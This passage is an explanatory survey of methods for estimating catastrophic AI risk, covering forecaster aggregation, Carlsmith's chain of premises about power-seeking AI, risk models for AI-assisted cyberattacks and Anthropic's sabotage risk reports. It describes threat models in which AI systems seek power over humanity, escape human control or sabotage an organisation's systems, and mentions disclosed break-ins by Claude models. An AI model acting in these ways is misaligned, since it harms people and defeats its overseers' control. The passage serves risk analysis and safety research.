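The 70% figure includes wars fought with AI, which the group allowed to count under both AI and war. A forecaster with the same expectations who counted only deaths caused by AI systems acting on their own would give a lower figure. Another member said their estimate varied between 0.2% and 20% depending on their mood, and suggested averaging across moods.

### Combining the answers

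Samotsvety's six forecasts for AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The median is 13% and the ordinary mean is 17.3%. The group instead used the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). To calculate it, one multiplies the *n* forecasters' odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result *G* back into a probability:

*G* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and the combined probability is *G*/(1 + *G*).

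This gives 9.7%. The choice of method alone can therefore change the group's estimate by a factor of 1.8.

The methods differ most in how they treat extreme answers. If the forecaster who said 1% had said 0.01%, the geometric mean of the odds would have halved to 4.8%, while the ordinary mean would have fallen only to 17.2% and the median would have stayed at 13%. High answers have more effect on the ordinary mean. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, one question about extinction or permanent disempowerment had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high probabilities.

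The median is a good summary when most people roughly agree and a few answers are careless or extreme, but a poor one when people fall into two camps. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Suppose a panel had 11 people who say 20% and 10 who say 0.12%. Its median would be 20%, but replacing one concerned member with a sceptic would reduce it to 0.12%. The same change would reduce the mean only from 10.5% to 9.6%.

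For a decision that depends on expected loss, the mean is better justified than the median. If each of the 21 people is thought equally likely to be right, the probability to use is the average of their answers. Means also suit the Delphi study because the five average probabilities for a risk add up to 100%, while five medians might not. But the mean gives full weight to people who answer 50% because they have no idea. It seems best to publish both the mean and the median, along with the spread, because a single median doesn't show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each one is. Murphy and colleagues found that these two sources each accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts.

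### Why the headline figures cannot be ranked

The table sets the main results side by side, with the 2023 survey of AI researchers for comparison.

| Survey | What counts | Period | Respondents | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, major harm | An event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Until the end of 2050 | AI experts | Median | 62% |
| LEAP, catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Until 2050 | AI experts | Median | 1% (slow progress), 5% (rapid) |
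| Saeri and colleagues | Top level in any of ten areas of harm | Five years from September 2025 | 34 to 163 specialists per risk | Mean | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |
| 2022 tournament, catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Until 2050 | 30 AI experts | Median | 5% |
| 2022 tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Until 2050 | 29 AI experts | Median | 1.1% |
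| Samotsvety | More than a million direct deaths in one year | Ten years from October 2024 | Six forecasters | Geometric mean of odds | 9.7% |
| 2023 researcher survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None stated | 1,321 AI researchers | Median | 5% |

The LEAP experts gave the highest estimate, 62%, but it covers the smallest disasters and one of the longest periods, so they aren't necessarily the most alarmed. The two 5% figures aren't equivalent either, because the one for catastrophe has a date and counts only deaths, while the one for disempowerment has no date and doesn't require anyone to die.

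The estimates are still hard to reconcile after conversion to similar periods. The LEAP figures imply a chance of about 16% by 2031 for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% by September 2030 for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone, on a scale where the comparable entries are a million deaths or $100 billion. The panel therefore gave a higher probability over a shorter period, even though its threshold was far higher for deaths and no lower for money.

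Several differences could explain this. The Delphi scale includes the collapse of democracy and the loss of privacy, which can happen without deaths or financial damage. Its probabilities are means, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards, and they come from specialists in each risk. They also apply only if nobody adds further safeguards, a condition that FRI did not set in its question about major harm.

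The two surveys may also count financial losses differently. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from online crime to the FBI in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expects $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. A few such years would add up to more than $100 billion. An expert in the Delphi study could reasonably have counted the part of that total that AI caused, while the LEAP question requires a single event. Without a group of people who answered both questions, nobody can tell how much each of these differences matters.

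Comparisons within one survey are safer than comparisons between surveys because the same people apply the same definition of catastrophe to each scenario. The LEAP experts gave figures for both rapid and slow progress. In the Delphi study, the estimated probability of a catastrophe caused by dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12% in the scenario with mitigations. These differences show what the respondents believe about progress and safeguards, even if all the absolute figures are too high or too low.

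### Beliefs and frequencies

A survey result for an unprecedented disaster summarizes beliefs, unlike a plane crash rate, which is calculated from counts of flights and crashes. The beliefs may be well informed, and the written reasons show which arguments they depend on, but nobody can check them against a record of past AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues make this point about their own results in a footnote. Elsewhere, they compare the 10% with limits from risk management and conclude that it would be intolerable under many frameworks, which treats the beliefs more like measured risks. A heading on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of 24 risks "have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes", without attributing this to expert opinion.

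A question's wording can change its meaning in ways that are easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) first report on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) appeared to give the experts' probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that FRI had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23% for the rapid scenario despite giving it no chance. FRI corrected the report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and it now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

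Because of this error, the 23% also can't be used to combine the later catastrophe forecasts, 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress, into one figure for 2050. That would require the probability of each scenario, and the 23% is not the probability of a scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also argues that even the slow scenario contained contested advances, and compares its household robot with one that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect until mid-2032. Experts who expected less progress by 2030 than the slow scenario described had no scenario that matched their view.

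The effect of wording on the answers is harder to measure. The 2023 survey asked AI researchers about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of a discussion at Harvard answered a modified version of the question, which added a remark about "unimpeded" development and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank space. The audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and more than two years had passed, so the wording may account for only a small part of the gap. A clean test would randomly assign two versions of the question to similar people.

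Selection bias is a problem even for careful surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists it as a limitation of expert surveys, along with framing effects and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through channels that included a public self-nomination form. If the people most worried about AI were also the most willing to answer three rounds of questions about it, the results would be too high.

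The best evidence on accuracy comes from the short-term questions in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Participants underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

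If AI progress is faster than forecasters expect, and they are right that faster progress is more dangerous, their risk estimates are probably too low, though other errors could outweigh this one. The same tournament participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they do not underestimate technological change in general.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups did much better than the public. That is some reason to give less weight to the public's 35% estimate for a major harm event. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. A simple rule that nothing will change would fail to predict a first catastrophe, but individual forecasters did not beat it on these questions, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

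The results are little help in choosing between the experts' 12% and the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. FRI found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. It had also rewarded participants for predicting others' long-term forecasts, because it could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy. People who did well at this tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the fifth who did best gave a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100. But that group had only five members, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters may be good at predicting one another because they are a small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

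Estimates of very small probabilities are especially doubtful. Karger says in the 80,000 Hours interview that researchers don't know how to elicit them, so the figures could be too high or too low. Few people have practice distinguishing a one-in-10,000 chance from a one-in-a-million chance, which were the superforecasters' estimates for catastrophe and extinction by 2030, respectively. If no AI catastrophe happens by then, that would barely help show which group was right, because the experts gave that outcome a probability of 99.65% and the superforecasters 99.99%.

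## Estimates from scenario models and incident counts

The surveys mostly asked people for a single probability covering every way a catastrophe could happen. Analysts can instead divide the question into parts that are easier to judge, or start from what AI systems have done so far. Four methods do this, and each produces a different quantity.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Usual target quantity |
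|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of conditional probabilities | A probability for each stage of an argument | One probability | Existential catastrophe by one route before a set date |
| Quantitative risk model | Attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage, with and without AI | Expected damage, with a range | Yearly damage from one type of attack |
| Frequency-severity model | How often events happen and how large they are | A distribution of total losses | Total loss over a chosen period |
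| Incident count | Years of operation and number of catastrophes | An upper limit on the rate | Catastrophes per year among systems like those observed |

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It covers one route to disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems that then gain power over humanity and keep it. Carlsmith set the horizon at 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

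He had in mind what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They are better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over humans would help those plans. Each probability below assumes that all earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
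|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
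| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In the last column, the estimated chance of more than $1 trillion in damage by this route is 13.5%, and that of an existential catastrophe is 5.1%. Carlsmith compares $1 trillion to the damage from about six Hurricane Katrinas. It is also a thousand times California's $1 billion threshold for property damage, though California's threshold counts only damage from a single incident, while Carlsmith's total can include many.

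In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. Raising each of the first five by about 15% (from 65% to 75%, for example, or from 40% to 46%) is enough to double the product. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### Routes that the chain leaves out

The product of the premises' probabilities covers only futures in which every premise is true. Carlsmith accepts that it is therefore a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. It leaves out cases where someone builds an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or where a system that lacks one of the three properties seeks power anyway. It also leaves out a takeover by persuasion and ordinary business, which could happen without ever causing $1 trillion in damage.

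He would add one or two percentage points for such cases. At least one premise is false in about 95% of futures, so this addition implies an average risk of 1% to 2% in those futures. Someone who agreed with every number in the table but thought the average was 5% would get a total of 9.9%, nearly twice the product.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith lists what has to happen for a catastrophe to occur, rather than what has to happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The researcher Nate Soares has a similar concern. A long list of required conditions makes an outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is catastrophe or safety. For example, suppose safety requires three things: somebody finds a way to make powerful AI safe, every developer uses it, and it keeps working as the systems improve. If each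 has an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, the chance of safety is 51% and the chance of catastrophe is 49%.

The number of stages can also affect the estimate. If a forecaster is reluctant to go above 90% for any premise, multiplying six premises gives at most 53%, and multiplying ten gives at most 35%. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. But he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions, so this is a weak test of whether the number of stages matters. Some outcomes do require many things to go wrong, though, and a direct forecast can hide that. Carlsmith also says his estimate may be biased upwards, because the people he discusses AI with most are heavily selected for being worried about it.

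The arithmetic cannot show whether a catastrophe needs all the stages. The 5.1% is best read as an estimate for one route, and an analyst has to add the others to estimate the total risk.

### From 6% to 12% by changing the scope

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay from 2023, tries to include every route to catastrophe that involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It assumes that AGI exists by 2070. It sorts the possible catastrophes into 16 types by whether developers compete intensely, whether AI improves quickly, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the systems are misaligned. For each type, the writers judged how much of the risk comes from loss of control and how likely humanity would be to recover.

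| | Loss of control | Other AGI causes | All AGI causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential (no recovery) | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The essay estimates about a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control and a 12% chance from all AGI causes. The other causes include nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely while people still control it. The 6% therefore covers only half of the estimated existential risk from AGI. Including recoverable catastrophes raises the total to 26%, more than four times the loss-of-control figure, though the underlying beliefs are the same.

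Some cases could go in either column. If a misaligned system starts a nuclear war, the essay counts it as loss of control. Counting it as a nuclear risk instead would lower the 5.7% and raise the 6.0% without changing the total.

The 26% at the bottom of the table is the weakest part of the model. It starts from forecasts on the website Metaculus, which gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. The essay multiplies these to get about 17%, then divides by 65%, a figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, to get 26%.

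That division assumes that AI cannot cause a catastrophe by 2100 unless AGI arrives by 2070, but AGI could arrive in 2075 and cause one in 2090. If the risk without AGI by 2070 is 10%, the 26% falls to about 21%, and the existential total falls from 11.7% to about 9%. A second error makes the estimate too low. The Metaculus question counts deaths, so the starting figure would omit a permanent dystopia that killed few people, even though the essay's definition of existential catastrophe includes it.

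The essay compares its 11.7% with Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10%, but the 11.7% is conditional on AGI existing by 2070, while Carlsmith's figure includes the possibility that nobody can build the systems by then. Dividing his original 5.1% by the 65% he gives his first premise yields 7.9%, which is a fairer comparison with the essay's 5.7% for loss of control.

### Bates's argument about averages

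All the inputs so far are single numbers. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that this hides an important spread in people's estimates, which for some stages range from almost zero to almost certain. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. They gave probabilities for six stages adapted from Carlsmith's, with no 2070 deadline and on the assumption that somebody invents AGI. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%.

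Bates then used a method from a study by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord of why humans have found no alien civilisations. A computer separately picks a random respondent's answer for each of the six stages and multiplies the answers. Of the 5,000 results, about half were below 3% and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of all the results was 1.6%.

A smaller case shows why the figures differ so much. In a chain with two stages, half the respondents say 90% and half say 10% for each stage. The average for each stage is 50%, so the product of the averages is 25%. Random picks give four equally likely results:

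| First stage | Second stage | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |

Three of the four results are below 10%, and their geometric mean is 9%. One low answer makes the product low, and a high answer at another stage can't offset it, since even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He recommends separate plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and more research into which one we live in.

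But the ordinary mean of the four products is still 25%. When the picks are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so simulation cannot lower it. Bates puts the simple average of his results at perhaps 15%, close to the estimate he set out to challenge. As with the survey answers, the ordinary mean is the figure to use for expected loss. The 1.6% summarizes the same results but gives less weight to the high ones. Bates makes a much stronger case for looking at the whole distribution than for using that number.

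Bates also warns that his method fails if the answers to different stages are related. In the two-stage example, if some people give the high answer at both stages and the rest give the low answer at both, the only possible products are 81% and 1%. Their mean is 41%, up from 25%. His survey may show this effect. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall probability averaged 23.2%, above the 18.7% from multiplying the stage averages, though inconsistent answers could also explain the gap.

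Bates set out to estimate only the risk from AGI that is out of control, so his 1.6% is also a poor estimate of how dangerous AGI is overall. One stage of his chain is the probability that people will refrain from deliberately giving AGI a catastrophic task, and the average answer was 62.5%. His estimate leaves out the other 37.5% of futures that reach this stage, or about 27% of all futures with AGI, though they may be among the worst.

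### Risk models for systems in use

Carlsmith and Bates were concerned with systems that did not yet exist. The research organisation SaferAI has developed a method for estimating how much present systems add to risks that already have a history, such as cybercrime. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe it in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their examples for cybercrime make 560 combinations, which they cut to a small set by looking at past attacks, plausibility and the ways AI could help.
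2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these four factors for attackers who use little or no AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, mainly scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
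6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

The expected yearly damage is the product of the four factors. These figures for an invented type of attack show how modest changes add up:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $25.9 million |

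No factor rises by more than 50%, but the expected damage is about 2.6 times as high. The $15.9 million difference is the *uplift*, or marginal risk from AI.

The chance that an attack succeeds usually needs its own model. If the attacker has to complete every stage, the probabilities multiply. If any one of several methods is enough, their chances combine the way yearly risks do over a longer period. An attacker with a 30% chance of getting in by deceiving an employee and an independent 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw has a 44% chance overall (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). If the next stage succeeds half the time, the chance of completing both stages is 22%.

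In step 5, the experts consider one test task at a time. They assume it is the hardest task a model can reliably solve and estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. They then discuss and revise their answers. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the analysts fit a curve with mean (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are its limits and *m* is its peak. With limits of 2 and 20 attempts and a peak at 5, the mean is 7. It is higher than the best guess of 5 because the range extends further above 5 than below it.

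The simulation then makes thousands of draws, each taking the values for every factor from a single expert. This preserves links between an expert's answers, such as pessimism about several factors at once, which Bates's random picking does not preserve.

The simulation produces a range of possible values for expected yearly damage, which differs from the range of damage that could occur in a year. Murray and colleagues explain that the randomness in their simulation represents uncertainty about the factors, not chance variation from year to year. A 10% chance that *expected* damage exceeds $1 billion is therefore different from a 10% chance that next year's damage does. If it were certain that a system had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a million deaths, their simulation would return one death a year, with no spread. They say their method probably understates total risk when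 losses have heavy tails, and they recommend modelling such losses separately.

#### The published cyber models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine types of cyberattack and measured losses as economic damage per year. They used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the scenarios. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

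In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The estimates rose significantly further for a hypothetical system that could reliably do every task in the two tests. All four factors contributed in different scenarios, so AI appeared to help attackers make more attempts and better ones. Neither low-skilled nor highly skilled attackers consistently gained more.

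The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the test tasks became harder. The language models' estimates of total risk were lower than the human experts' and had less uncertainty. This combination is worrying because the method used language models in most of the scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Their description of current AI is also out of date, because OpenAI has since placed a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

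Like Carlsmith's estimate, this method can miss routes to harm. Risk analysts normally add a "leak" term for ways of succeeding that nobody has modelled, but the SaferAI researchers set it to zero for simplicity. In the example above, a 5% chance of succeeding some other way would raise the 22% to about 26%. The researchers also chose scenarios that favour types of attack that have happened before. They think this is reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months, but the same reasoning would not support a ten-year forecast.

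They also don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. The field is still small. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, lists SaferAI's framework among the few publications that have become the field's methodological foundation.

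The researchers intend the method to cover weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as cybercrime, but not slow, diffuse harm such as disruption of the labour market. Cybercrime is the easiest case because it has a baseline from before AI existed, which loss of control over AI cannot have.

### Insurance models and invented scenarios

Carpenter and colleagues start from a simple insurance model in which the number of events and the size of each are both random, the *compound Poisson process*:

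*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*).

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of events up to time *t*, each *Z* is the loss from one event, and *X*(*t*) is the total loss. If events happen at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of exactly *k* events in *t* years is

P(*N*(*t*) = *k*) = e^(−λ*t*) (λ*t*)^*k* / *k*!,

and the expected total loss is λ*t* multiplied by the average loss per event.

If AI errors at electricity companies cause a serious power failure once every five years on average, λ is 0.2. If nine in ten of these failures cost $100 million and one in ten costs $5 billion, the average loss per failure is $590 million.

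| | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 0.2 | 2 |
| Chance of no failure | 82% | 14% |
| Expected total loss | $118 million | $1.18 billion |
| Chance of at least one $5 billion failure | 2.0% | 18% |

The model gives both an expected loss and an exceedance probability. The chance of losing more than $1 billion in one year is almost the same as the chance of a $5 billion failure, because the smaller type of failure would have to happen 11 times that year to exceed $1 billion.

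The calculation assumes that the rate is constant, that one event doesn't change the likelihood of the next, and that the sizes of events are independent of one another and of how many occur. These assumptions could easily fail for AI. One flaw in a widely used AI model could cause ten power failures in a week, or the first disaster could lead a government to ban the product. Carpenter and colleagues call the model simplistic and then use a more general type of process.

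One proposal for estimating catastrophic risk focuses on which events the calculation includes. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have been imagined but have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on the historical record counts only the first group and so gives the other two a probability of zero. Under the proposal, one team would write detailed catastrophic scenarios, and insurance underwriters, who price risks, would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Each scenario moves an event from the third group to the second, so that the calculation can include it.

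Suppose the team adds a scenario in which an attack shuts down the power grid of half a continent for weeks. The underwriters estimate that such an attack would happen once in 500 years and cost $200 billion. In a compound Poisson model, the rates of independent types of event add up, so λ rises from 0.2 to 0.202. The new scenario adds $400 million to the expected yearly loss, raising it from $118 million to $518 million. The chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year rises only from 2.0% to 2.2%.

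Most of the expected loss now comes from an event that has never happened, and the underwriters guessed its rate. If their guess is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected loss could be as low as $158 million or as high as $4.1 billion. The rate is as much a matter of judgement as the answers in an expert survey, and using it in a formula doesn't make it more certain.

The United States already asks insurers to do part of this work. A 2024 data request under its terrorism insurance programme described a bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, specified the street corner and wind direction, and asked each company to estimate its losses. This exercise estimates the size of a loss, *Z*, but not the rate, because it assumes the attack happens. Carpenter and colleagues want estimates of both the rate and the size of losses for AI.

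They argue that the people who write the scenarios should be independent of those who estimate the probabilities. They also expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears, because underwriters would have to give a frightening story a definite and perhaps very low probability. But it could have the opposite effect, because a vivid, detailed account can make an event seem more likely even though each added detail makes it less likely. The calculation also omits events the team did not imagine, however many scenarios it writes.

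### What a record without catastrophes can show

An analyst can avoid imagined scenarios altogether by counting years of operation and catastrophes. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *n* system-years is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 system-years without a catastrophe, the upper bound is about 0.003 per system-year, or one in 333 years. The true rate could be far lower, since the bound is not a best estimate. A single catastrophe in *n* system-years would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

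The upper bound seems to depend on what counts as a system. If each customer counts as a system, three years of use by a million customers is three million system-years, and the upper bound is one catastrophe per million customer-years. At that rate, a million customers would have one catastrophe a year between them. If all the customers count as one system, the same record is three system-years and the upper bound is 3/3, which is also one a year. Dividing the record into more units lowers the limit for each unit but not for society.

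Short records therefore prove very little about rare disasters. An industry would need about 15,000 years without a given type of accident to show from its record alone that such accidents happen less than once in 5,000 years, the British limit for industrial accidents with 50 or more deaths. Murray and colleagues mention that American aviation rules allow failures that prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Confirming that by counting would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, so aviation engineers also have to rely on tests and models of each component.

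The same researchers point out that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their rate, but the bound is loose. Ten years without an attack give a limit of 0.3 attacks a year. If AI models have been able to help with such an attack for only one year, the limit for the relevant period is three a year, which rules out almost nothing.

#### Near misses

The count is the same for a year in which nothing went wrong and a year in which luck prevented a disaster. If ten incidents each had a 5% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would be a 60% chance that none did. The break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are evidence about the risk, but they add nothing to a count of catastrophes.

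An analyst can estimate the rate of catastrophes by multiplying the rate of such incidents by the chance that one escalates. Five near misses a year, each with a 5% chance of escalating, would imply 0.25 catastrophes a year. But someone has to estimate the 5%, and the count misses incidents that never come to light. Murray and colleagues consider reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and past incidents may reveal little about how new models behave. A rise in reports could also reflect better reporting rather than more danger.

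#### Changing technology

The 3/*n* rule assumes that past and future systems are alike. After four years without a catastrophe, it gives an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year. If the rate has doubled each year, however, the four years are equivalent to only 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ = 1.875 years at the latest rate. The upper bound is then 1.6 for the fourth year and, if the doubling continues, 3.2 for the fifth, more than four times the simple rule's figure. Safeguards can instead lower the rate, so an analyst needs a reason to believe that the old years are comparable before counting them at all.

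Counting past events cannot measure the risk of human extinction, because anyone alive to count will find no past extinctions of humanity, however high the risk was.

#### Rare failures of a model

A related line of research tries to estimate how often a model would fail without waiting for a failure. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagines an AI engineering assistant *M* and a detector *C* that recognises catastrophic suggestions. The quantity to estimate is

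P(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1), for requests *x* from a distribution *D*.

If this probability is low enough, even billions of test requests may not produce a failure. The researchers therefore look for structure inside the model. In their example, a catastrophic suggestion requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active in one request in a hundred. The probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, if the features are independent, but one in a hundred if they always become active together, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

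The Alignment Research Center reported that its methods had not yet beaten *importance sampling*, an established technique that tests unusual inputs more often and then corrects for this. The center also doesn't know how to build a detector as reliable as the one in the example.

Even an exact answer would measure only the model's behaviour. A failure rate of one in a billion means about one failure a day if people send the model a billion requests a day, and about one every three years if they send a million. How many people a failure harms depends on whether anyone follows the model's suggestion and whether someone else stops them. To estimate expected deaths or damage from the failure rate, an analyst would still need to model those later stages, as SaferAI does for cyberattacks.

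## Estimates in AI developers' own risk reports

Developers have more information for estimating harm than anyone else, including usage records and access to models that outsiders cannot test. They also have a commercial interest in reporting low risk. Anthropic appears to publish the most detailed risk estimates of any developer, and it has changed what they measure several times since 2025.

### The first assessments

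In May 2025, Anthropic held that confident quantitative claims about the risk from its models were not feasible. That October it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial assessment of a single risk, namely that a model's misaligned actions might contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

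The pilot was practice for a rule in Anthropic's safety policy. Once a model passed a certain capability threshold, the company would have to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risk from misalignment to an acceptable level. No model had reached the threshold yet. Bowman and colleagues called the document a "risk report" because it described the risk as they saw it and did not claim that the risk was below a level set in advance. Readers therefore have no limit to compare the estimate with.

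Anthropic (2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 and relied mostly on evidence up to 20 August, ten weeks before publication. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. They did not think these two judgments were enough, so they also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one.

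By February 2026 it had become harder to rule out that the newest model, Opus 4.6, had passed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) writes on its policy page that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than the company would have liked. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy and introduced regular reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026).

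### Four ratings in February

The first of these reports came out the same month. Anthropic describes it as an assessment of the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. It covers four threat models, or routes by which AI could lead to serious harm:

| Threat model | What could happen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with powerful access tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
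| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or AI systems with dangerous goals use the new technology to cause harm | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources gain access to them | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

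It is unclear how many levels this scale has. "Very low but not negligible" may be a step above "very low", or it may be the same level with a warning added. The table treats "low" and "very low" as separate ratings, but just after it Anthropic uses "low" to summarize all four risks, including those rated "very low".

Anthropic aims to address both marginal and absolute risk for each threat model. But the report's summary gives only one rating per threat model, so someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether that rating describes marginal or absolute risk.

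Absolute risk, as Anthropic uses the term, assumes that every developer has similar models and practices, so it can also be far from the actual total. Suppose there are five developers, and each would add 0.1 percentage points of risk if it worked as Anthropic does. The absolute risk is then about 0.5 points. If the other four have weaker safeguards and add 0.4 points each, the actual total is about 1.7 points. Anthropic's figure can be used to judge whether its own practices would be good enough if everyone adopted them, which is useful for setting a standard but not for predicting a disaster.

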